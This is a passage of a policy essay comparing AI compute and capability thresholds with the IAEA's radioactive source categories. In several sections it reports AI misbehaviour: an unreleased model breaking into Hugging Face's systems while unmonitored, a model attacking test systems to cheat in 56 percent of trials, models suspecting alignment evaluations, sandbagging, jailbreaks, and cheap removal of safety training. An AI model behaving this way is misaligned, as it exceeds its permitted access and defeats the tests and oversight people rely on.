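| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None, but the developer can contest the result | August 2, 2025 |
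| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in annual revenue | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Fullest duties only for large developers, judged by revenue | January 1, 2027, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The tenfold difference between the EU and state thresholds greatly affects how many models exceed them. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP and none was known to exceed 10^26 (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

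The revenue tests have no counterpart in the tiers for radioactive materials. A cobalt source is as dangerous in a poor clinic as in a rich one, and the Goiânia source caused harm after its owner had abandoned it. Revenue indicates which developers can afford to comply. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that compute already does this, because a developer that can pay for a huge training run can also pay for compliance. If so, the revenue test mainly benefits well-funded start-ups with very large models and few sales, and it isn't obvious why they should have lighter duties.

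An earlier American rule is the closest AI policy has come to the radioactive tables, which set a separate limit for each radionuclide. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

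### Estimating training compute

For many language models, the calculation is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and the tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

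Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half of the American one.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

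6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Moonshot's model was trained with less than a third of the compute set as the EU threshold, and about a thirteenth of the compute used to train Llama. Yet Moonshot reported a score of about 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while Llama scored about 51 percent. Anyone with the files can run either model.

The Kimi calculation also shows how an estimate can go wrong. The European Commission gives the formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Entering all trillion of Kimi's parameters would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about nine times the threshold, when the model is actually well below it.

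A developer can check the result against its hardware records by multiplying the total chip time by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed actually achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama. The guidelines take the peak speed of an H100 as 989 trillion operations a second, and 40 percent is a reasonable figure for the share achieved:

30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

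Measurement error is a minor problem for compute thresholds. The two methods of estimating compute differ by about 16 percent. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent and asks the developer to report its figure to two significant digits, along with the method used. That tolerance makes the compute figure about as precise as the radioactive tiers, where rounding a D value down to one digit can move a boundary by a third.

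### A number without an injury behind it

The IAEA worked back from an injury to each D value. Nobody has done the same for compute.

The 10^23 figure is based on how much compute developers typically use for training. The European Commission estimated the training compute of eight models, most with between one and four billion parameters, at 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It first proposed a lower figure, but raised it after deciding that some of its original examples, which academic and nonprofit groups had trained for research, weren't representative.

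The 10^25 figure is also tied to a relative standard. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model can therefore be in the top tier because it matches the most advanced models, whether or not those models could hurt anyone. An equivalent rule for radioactive material would put the strongest sources of the day in Category 1, whatever their activity.

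The argument linking compute to harm has two steps. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more damage. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports the AI researcher Sara Hooker's objection to the first step, which is that these "laws" are only patterns in past data. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), Hooker also argues that the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable and that risk doesn't always rise with compute. The second step seems weaker. Extra compute may make a model better at translating contracts without making it better at designing a pathogen, and the FLOP count would be the same whichever skill improved.

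Proposed compute thresholds vary widely, partly because there is no specific injury from which to calculate them. Scholefield and colleagues list proposed international limits of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. If experts disagreed as much about cesium, some would put the dangerous amount at 0.1 TBq and others at 1,000 TBq. Some of the spread is political, since the proposals attach different consequences to their limits and accept different amounts of risk, but experts who agreed on the hazard would be unlikely to differ by that much.

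Some numbers in the radioactive system also have no dose calculation behind them. The IAEA chose its category boundaries at 1,000 and 0.01 times the D value largely by judgment. Because the D value is based on the risk of injury, those boundaries still have some connection to harm. Compute thresholds are not based on any comparable value.

The EU follows the logic of the IAEA's ranking in one respect. The IAEA ranks a radioactive source by the harm it could do without its shielding. Similarly, a developer can contest the EU's systemic-risk label by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The European Commission counts safeguards as part of complying with the duties that come with the label, and they don't exempt a developer from those duties.

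### Known in advance, but hard to check afterward

The main similarity between compute and activity is that people can know both before anything goes wrong. Developers have to reserve chips months ahead, so they know roughly how much compute a training run will take. The European Commission expects them to estimate this before the main run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers with lower estimates must keep tracking their total compute.

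The main practical argument for using compute is that developers often discover a model's dangerous abilities only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then somebody may have stolen the model or used it to cause harm. Belfield makes this argument while agreeing that it would be more direct to regulate the abilities themselves.

Once a model has been trained, a compute threshold is harder to check than an activity limit. An inspector with a detector can measure a cobalt source without trusting its owner, but no comparable test measures the compute used to train a finished model. If the model's files are public, anyone can count the parameters, but the files don't show how many tokens the developer used. The regulator has to rely on the developer's records or on evidence from the data center. Belfield suggests usage reports from large data centers and, in time, inspections.

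Belfield directly compares AI chips with nuclear technology. Training a leading model takes expensive, visible buildings full of advanced chips, which officials can detect and count. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates limits on nuclear exports, and each good on its control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Belfield therefore proposes an international agency modeled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also draws on nuclear non-proliferation in its plan for halting training runs above a limit.

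Both comparisons are with the control of weapons material, a different system from the licensing of gauges and therapy machines. They are more convincing for chips than for models. A chip is a physical object that customs officers can find, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them, which is impossible with cobalt. Belfield also says the case would be much weaker if scaling stopped working, if developers could spread training across many sites, or if algorithms improved significantly, as they have for years.

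### One unit for different hazards

Under the EU guidelines, every operation counts equally, regardless of its numerical precision. Every decay likewise counts equally in becquerels, which is why radiation regulators need a table with a separate limit for each radionuclide, but no current AI law has a comparable table.

Executive Order 14110 began to vary its limits by type of model, setting a lower one for biological models, presumably because a small model trained on the right data could be as worrying as a much larger general one. The EU's criterion has almost the opposite effect, because specialization can take a model out of the tiers for general-purpose models altogether. Under the guidelines, a model trained only on weather patterns or physical systems isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, because it can't generate language or images and does only a few things. A model trained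 only on DNA would probably be left out for the same reason.

A proper table for AI would list a separate amount of compute for each kind of hazard. Filling it in would require knowing, for example, how much training on chemistry papers a model needs before it can give serious help with a poison. The IAEA could use decades of accidents and medical records to work out its D values. There is far less evidence about AI, and it comes from testing models, so a regulator might prefer to use the test results directly.

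### Which amounts add up

A company with several radioactive sources has to combine them using the sum of fractions. The EU adds up compute too, but only within a single model. Its 10^25 threshold counts all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions listed in the guidelines.

| Counts toward the total | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
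| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer threw away | Generating synthetic data that is available to the public |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one | Training a larger model that served as a teacher |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

A developer that trains three separate models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each stays below the threshold, although the models use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total. This is reasonable because two middling models owned by the same company don't combine into an excellent one, whereas two cobalt sources side by side are more dangerous than one.

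The rule for modifying someone else's model is odder, because the threshold rises with the compute used to train the original. A company that fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of that compute. If it can't find out the original figure and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A third of Llama's compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama, enough for a new model to be presumed to pose systemic risk, without taking on a developer's duties. Few companies use anything like that much compute for fine-tuning, and the rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork.

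### Decay and better algorithms

A cobalt-60 source moves into less dangerous categories as it decays, but a model's training compute never falls. Developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute over time, because researchers keep finding more efficient training methods.

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who examined language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. At exactly threefold, a tenfold saving takes:

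log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The table compares this with the 40 TBq cobalt source from the discussion of categories.

| Years passed | Compute for the performance that first took 10^25 FLOP | Activity of the cobalt source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 40 TBq |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 35 TBq |
| 2.1 | 10^24 FLOP | 30 TBq |
| 4.2 | 10^23 FLOP | 23 TBq |

Both columns fall, but the effect on a fixed limit is different. Cobalt becomes less dangerous as it decays, so the limit stays correct and an old source drops below it. With compute, a fixed limit gradually lets through more capable models. After a little over four years of threefold annual gains, a developer could use 10^23 FLOP, which the EU uses only to identify general-purpose models, to match the performance that once took 10^25.

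The rate is also much less certain than a half-life. Physicists know cobalt's half-life to within a fraction of a percent, and it is the same everywhere. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so a tenfold saving could take anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9 years. Their data end in 2023, and their measure was how well models predict text, which leaves out most of the later gains from fine-tuning. The comparison between Llama and Kimi suggests a faster pace, with a thirteenfold saving in one year and a better score. But it covers only one pair of models and one test, and some of Kimi's advantage probably came from training after the main run, which the formula leaves out.

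Nearly everyone agrees that the thresholds need updating. The AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest reviewing them as often as every couple of months. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have governments meet at least once a year. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says the threshold should change to reflect better algorithms and hardware, and the European Commission can change it without a new law.

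The harder question is whether to raise or lower the threshold. France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Their position fits the wording of the Act. If the top tier is for models that match the most advanced ones, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models use more compute. But if the purpose is to catch models above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. The IAEA never faced this choice because it defined danger by an injury to the human body, which doesn't change from year to year. The European Commission has said that it doesn't regard high-impact capabilities as a fixed level, which favors raising the threshold. Raising it will keep the paperwork manageable, but it will also release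 some models from the duties even though they are as capable as before.

Regulators could keep the standard constant by tying the threshold to performance. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an early draft of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The draft covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that regulators lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. Either method would link an amount of compute to its effect, roughly as the D value does for activity. But developers would have to predict their models' scores before training, which would remove some of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

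Meanwhile, the EU threshold was still 10^25 in late July. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to a change and that tens of models would soon pass the threshold. The NRC took nearly eleven years to propose a fix for its germanium-68 default, which was too strict that whole time. An outdated compute threshold can be too strict and too lenient at once, because it can cover models that are no longer remarkable and miss smaller ones that are.

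### Distillation and inference compute

Developers have two other common ways to get more from less training compute. One is distillation, in which they train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so that the student learns faster than it would from ordinary text. The other is to use more compute at inference, when people use the model, by letting it reason longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut training compute by up to about tenfold, and that a hundred to a thousand times more inference compute can often make up for about a hundredfold less training.

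Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total, but the compute used to generate the teacher's private outputs does. Leaving out the teacher's training is practical because a developer who used another company's model may not know how much compute went into it. The IAEA handled a similar problem differently when it set plutonium-241's D value to allow for the americium it decays into. A regulator who treated distillation the same way would look at what the student can do and give much less weight to the teacher's FLOP count. Pistillo and Villalobos instead propose that regulators adjust the student's total to allow for the compute that distillation saves.

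A bigger gap is that none of the thresholds counts the compute used for inference. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses much more compute for each answer. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability among the leading models.

Activity has a similar limitation, since the dose also depends on how long someone stays near the source. The IAEA dealt with this by assuming a standard exposure, such as carrying the source in a pocket for 10 hours. AI regulators could likewise assume a standard amount of inference, and ask what a model can do with, say, $1,000 worth of computing on a problem. They would have to update the figure as computing became cheaper. They would also have to test the model, which they could do only after it was built.

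The gap is smaller for harms that require a model to work at scale. A developer pays for training once, but someone pays for inference every time the model is used, so most people can't afford a capability that costs thousands of dollars per answer. That cost offers little protection if a single good answer is enough to cause the harm.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler know about these problems but still defend compute thresholds for a limited purpose. They see training compute as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look, as Scholefield and colleagues report. The alternatives are mostly worse. There is no standard measure of training data quality, and a model's design is hard to express as a number. Parameter count tends to rise with compute anyway and is harder to monitor. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues take a similar view in a 2025 paper on the role of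 compute thresholds. According to Ansari, they consider thresholds practical as long as regulators also test models and monitor them after release.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that a threshold's accuracy as a proxy for risk matters less when the duties it triggers are light. They distinguish rules about what a developer may build from rules about process, such as registering a model or documenting its risks. A poor proxy would be a serious problem for the first kind. For the second, the worst result is that some companies "accidentally" do paperwork that regulators didn't need, and Casper and colleagues consider this burden negligible compared with the risks. Hooker's criticisms, though strong against a threshold that triggers a ban, are therefore much weaker against one that requires only paperwork.

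That explains why it does little harm to catch a model that turns out to be safe, but it doesn't address the dangerous models that the filter misses because of better algorithms, distillation and inference. If light duties are such a small burden, that suggests registration should start well below 10^25 FLOP, with only the heavier duties reserved for larger models. The EU partly does this with its two tiers. The American states have instead set a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Moonshot could have used more than 30 times as much compute for Kimi's main training run without reaching it.

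As a second safeguard, the EU lets the Commission move a model that falls below the threshold into the top tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The IAEA similarly assigned some uses of radioactive material to a more dangerous category than their activity suggested. But it was working through a list of 68 combinations of use and radionuclide, most of which had existed for decades. The Commission has to notice each new model, often when the developer had no duty to report it.

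Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as updating the cutoff. One alternative they mention is the number of people who use a model. Unlike compute or activity, this would reflect how many people a failure could reach. But a developer learns how many users a model has only after releasing it, which is too late for the earliest duties.

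## Capability thresholds for AI compared with injury-based categories

Training compute is a weak indicator of the harm a model could do. To set a capability threshold, a developer instead starts with a harm, such as a biological weapons attack, and describes the ability that would let a model help someone cause it. The developer then tests its models for that ability and adds safeguards to any model that has it or might have it. The IAEA similarly started its ranking with a severe injury, but it could convert that injury into a number of becquerels.

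### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework of capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers a similar list. The table shows one threshold from each framework, using the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

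| | Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | OpenAI: Critical level for cyberattacks | Google DeepMind: first level for weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to get and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack from only a general goal | Helping people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
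| Tests | No fixed list; the company argues its case from tests and other evidence | Automated benchmarks and assessments by experts | "Early warning" tests, with an alert level meant to leave a margin |
| Consequence | Filters on the model's answers, exemptions for trusted users, constant attempts to break the safeguards, and protection against theft | A halt to further development until the company has specified strong enough safeguards | A documented safety argument before release, and protection against theft |

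These companies are concerned with far larger harms than the IAEA, which starts from an injury to one person. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition counts economic loss, which the NRC refuses to do, but the threshold is so high that a dirty bomb costing $24 billion to $30 billion, the estimate GAO uses against the NRC, would not reach it.

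OpenAI and Anthropic each compare a model's help with what people could do at a fixed date. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for its High biological level, and Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 for weapons of a new kind. A fixed baseline keeps the level of danger constant, as the IAEA's injury-based categories do, whereas the EU's standard changes with the most advanced models. But the comparison gets harder to run every year because fewer people work without newer tools.

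Like the D values, these thresholds leave out some harms. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that company frameworks concentrate on catastrophic misuse and neglect slower harms, such as discrimination and misinformation. That description is fair, but a company could deal with those harms under other rules, just as regulators limit cancer risk through dose limits instead of the five categories.

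### The missing dose

The IAEA could link an injury to a radioactive source's activity through a known dose, such as 25 Gy for tissue death. AI developers can describe a harm and a scenario, but they have no equivalent of the dose. For example, nobody knows how many correct answers about virology would amount to the ability to make a weapon.

Developers therefore test parts of the ability and judge the whole from the results. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, lists tests of laboratory troubleshooting, knowledge of biological risks and the prediction of protein function, among others. The thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", where the IAEA's calculation uses a figure of 25 Gy, so two careful experts could see the same results and disagree about whether the help was significant.

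AI research is the area where the companies come closest to a number. One way a model can reach Anthropic's threshold is by helping to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic gives an example in which compute and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year. Multiplying the two gives the growth in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

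year at double the pace: 9 × 9 = 81 times

OpenAI sets one version of its Critical level at five times the 2024 pace of AI progress, sustained for several months. If the baseline is ninefold growth in effective compute a year, as in Anthropic's example, a full year at five times that pace would multiply effective compute by 9⁵, or about 59,000. The two companies share a concern, but their numbers are far apart.

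Even with a number, the measurement is difficult, because the company has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true, because Anthropic's definition covers expected progress as well as observed progress. This is similar to a regulator putting a cobalt source in Category 1 because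 the owner plans to buy more cobalt. Counting expected progress makes more sense for AI than for cobalt because AI safeguards take months to build.

### What the tests can establish

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cyberattacks, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows only that the model is beyond the top of the scale, and OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. A test that small is imprecise. If a model solved 10 of the 20, its true success rate on such flaws could be from about 30 to 70 percent.

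The expert assessments were more convincing. The experts tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Success in a test shows directly that a model has an ability, but failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have brought it out.

Developers often extend what a model can do by building "scaffolding" around it, software that lets it plan, use other programs and check its own work. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, scaffolding remains a key factor in what the best systems can do. With tools such as search and the ability to run code, AI agents are becoming more useful for parts of biological design. A test of the model without tools or scaffolding could miss this. OpenAI's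 definition of the Critical level accordingly refers to a model with tools, and its published results for Astra come from a version with special access to cyber functions, not the ordinary product.

Raman and colleagues recommend margins of safety, in which developers set the alarm below the real threshold to allow for what their tests miss. Anthropic's early policy had a sixfold buffer and required testers to use 1 percent of compute to bring out a model's abilities. Anthropic replaced both with more general requirements in 2024, partly because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. That reason is honest, but uncertainty about the size of a margin is usually a reason to make it bigger. OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. It acted in August once it could not rule out the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down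 Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and confirmed the level three weeks later.

Safeguards can also hide an ability, because a model that refuses to answer may look as if it doesn't know. Testers therefore need a version without safeguards, much as the IAEA ranks a source without its shielding. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of this kind for biological misuse. The testers received several variants of one model with different safeguards, including one with none, and found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models. An early variant without its external filters rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After the testers reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all. Every variant with the full safeguards had refused them throughout. The testers had 18 days from first access to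 their final report.

In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company wasn't running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models, which requires about 20 percent more compute. Unlike the five radiation cases, where control failed, this one began with a mistake in judging the hazard.

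### When a model suspects a test

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and alignment tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. A model can appear riskier than another on capability tests but safer on alignment tests. Astra was more capable in cyberattacks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but behaved better in an alignment test. OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

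Such a test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had already listed this kind of awareness among the limitations of its argument that its models were safe.

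The 96 percent figure doesn't show that the model's suspicion changed its behavior. If the model were equally suspicious during most of its ordinary work, its good behavior might carry over. The figure is also weak evidence about capability tests, where the corresponding worry is "sandbagging", or performing worse than the model could. Under OpenAI's framework, testers are to overcome sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. In both kinds of test, the error would make a model look safer than it is. Radiation inspectors don't have this problem, because cobalt decays at the same rate whether or not it is being measured.

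### One model under two kinds of permission

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

OpenAI made a similar division when it released Astra in September. The public got a version with strict safeguards, and a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to later give those functions to more people who defend computer systems.

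The difference between Fable and Mythos resembles the difference between a general and a specific license. Fable's safeguards are meant to work no matter who the user is, like the housing of a factory's fixed gauge. Mythos goes only to vetted users, like a road crew's portable gauge. The IAEA ranks a radioactive source as if it had no shielding. By that logic, Fable and Mythos would belong in one category, because a thief who stole the model's files could get the same abilities from either.

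The safeguards on a model are less dependable than a steel housing, because people keep inventing new ways around them. In OpenAI's tests with "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

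1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further filters and monitoring behind the refusals, so the actual risk is probably much lower. But a regulator who approved a radioactive gauge wouldn't expect thousands of people to try to break its lock.

A developer that hosts its model has an advantage that no radiation regulator has, because it can watch how people use the model, correct a fault everywhere at once, and cut off a customer within minutes. A customer also can't abandon the model, as the clinic in Goiânia abandoned its cesium in an empty building, because the model stays on the developer's computers.

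The main weakness is that the company reviewing the applicants also sells to them. No regulator reviews Fable's safeguards or the applications for Mythos, although a regulator would do this for gauges. Strict safeguards also hinder honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's might slow or stop legitimate work, including cyberdefense. A company under commercial pressure therefore has reasons to loosen both the safeguards and the vetting.

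### A proposal for three tiers of access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that independent public bodies decide who may use which systems. It distinguishes this from the companies' frameworks, which cover what a developer must do as its models become more capable.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Can anyone download the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
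| 1. Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
| 2. Exploration | Research and development | Users who register and identify themselves, with stricter terms for more capable systems | Sometimes |
| 3. Frontier | The most capable systems and the most serious uses | Organizations that have passed a review, with records of their use | No |

A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The regulator gives each of these a tier and takes the highest:

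T = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

A model for designing biological molecules could therefore be placed in Tier 3 because of its field, even if it is small and has little autonomy. That closes a gap in the EU's rules, which would probably exclude a model trained only on DNA from the tiers for general-purpose AI. Declaring a harmless purpose can't lower a system's tier. The IAEA similarly moved sources up because of how people use them.

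Taking the maximum is simple, but it doesn't account for combinations. A system just below Tier 3 on all four MAIAM measures stays in Tier 2, whereas under the sum of fractions, two sources that each reach 60 percent of a limit together exceed it. Toh and Jain argue that autonomy multiplies the consequences of misuse, which suggests that a system that scores high on both autonomy and capability deserves more caution than either score alone would justify.

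Their strongest argument concerns models that anyone can download. They cite work by Simon Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. A safety test of the original model is worth little if nobody tests the altered copies. Once people have copies, the developer can't monitor, correct or withdraw them. Publicly releasing a frontier model is therefore like distributing radioactive sources in housings that buyers can remove at little cost, except that each buyer can also make more sources.

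The proposal would be a large change. Read strictly, Tier 3 would rule out the general release of Fable or Astra, even with their safeguards, because ordinary users are not organizations that have passed a review. Toh and Jain accept that restrictions would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands and that some developers would publish their models anyway. A more basic problem is the lack of capability cutoffs. Toh and Jain define access as a function that falls as capability, autonomy and consequences rise, but they don't say how steeply. A regulator would have the outline of a table like the IAEA's but would still need to set the equivalent of its D values.

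### Who writes the thresholds

The NRC publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and estimated costs, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule that licensees can't change. AI companies write their own thresholds, test their own models against them and decide when to change them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

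The most important change to Anthropic's policy came on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had repeated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow if other companies don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead.

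The argument has some merit, since the total risk depends on every developer. It also shows why a voluntary threshold is weak exactly when following it becomes burdensome. A hospital isn't allowed to stop guarding its cobalt just because another hospital has, and neither has to trust the other because the same rule binds both.

OpenAI had similar freedom with Astra. Its framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back some large training runs for longer. On August 18, with Astra near the threshold, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. On September 1, it placed Astra at the Critical level and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. It released the model two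 days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The safeguards may well have been good enough, and OpenAI had delayed the model to build them. But outsiders had no formal chance to object before OpenAI, which would profit from the release, approved it.

Companies sometimes use this freedom to be stricter than any law. Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. A regulator would have found it hard to move that fast. Anthropic issued five versions of its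 policy in under five months in 2026, while public rulemaking is far slower, as the germanium-68 case shows. Rulemaking doesn't guarantee the public a hearing either, since the NRC's tied vote ended the Category 3 proposal before anyone could comment.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes moving part of this power to government through a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

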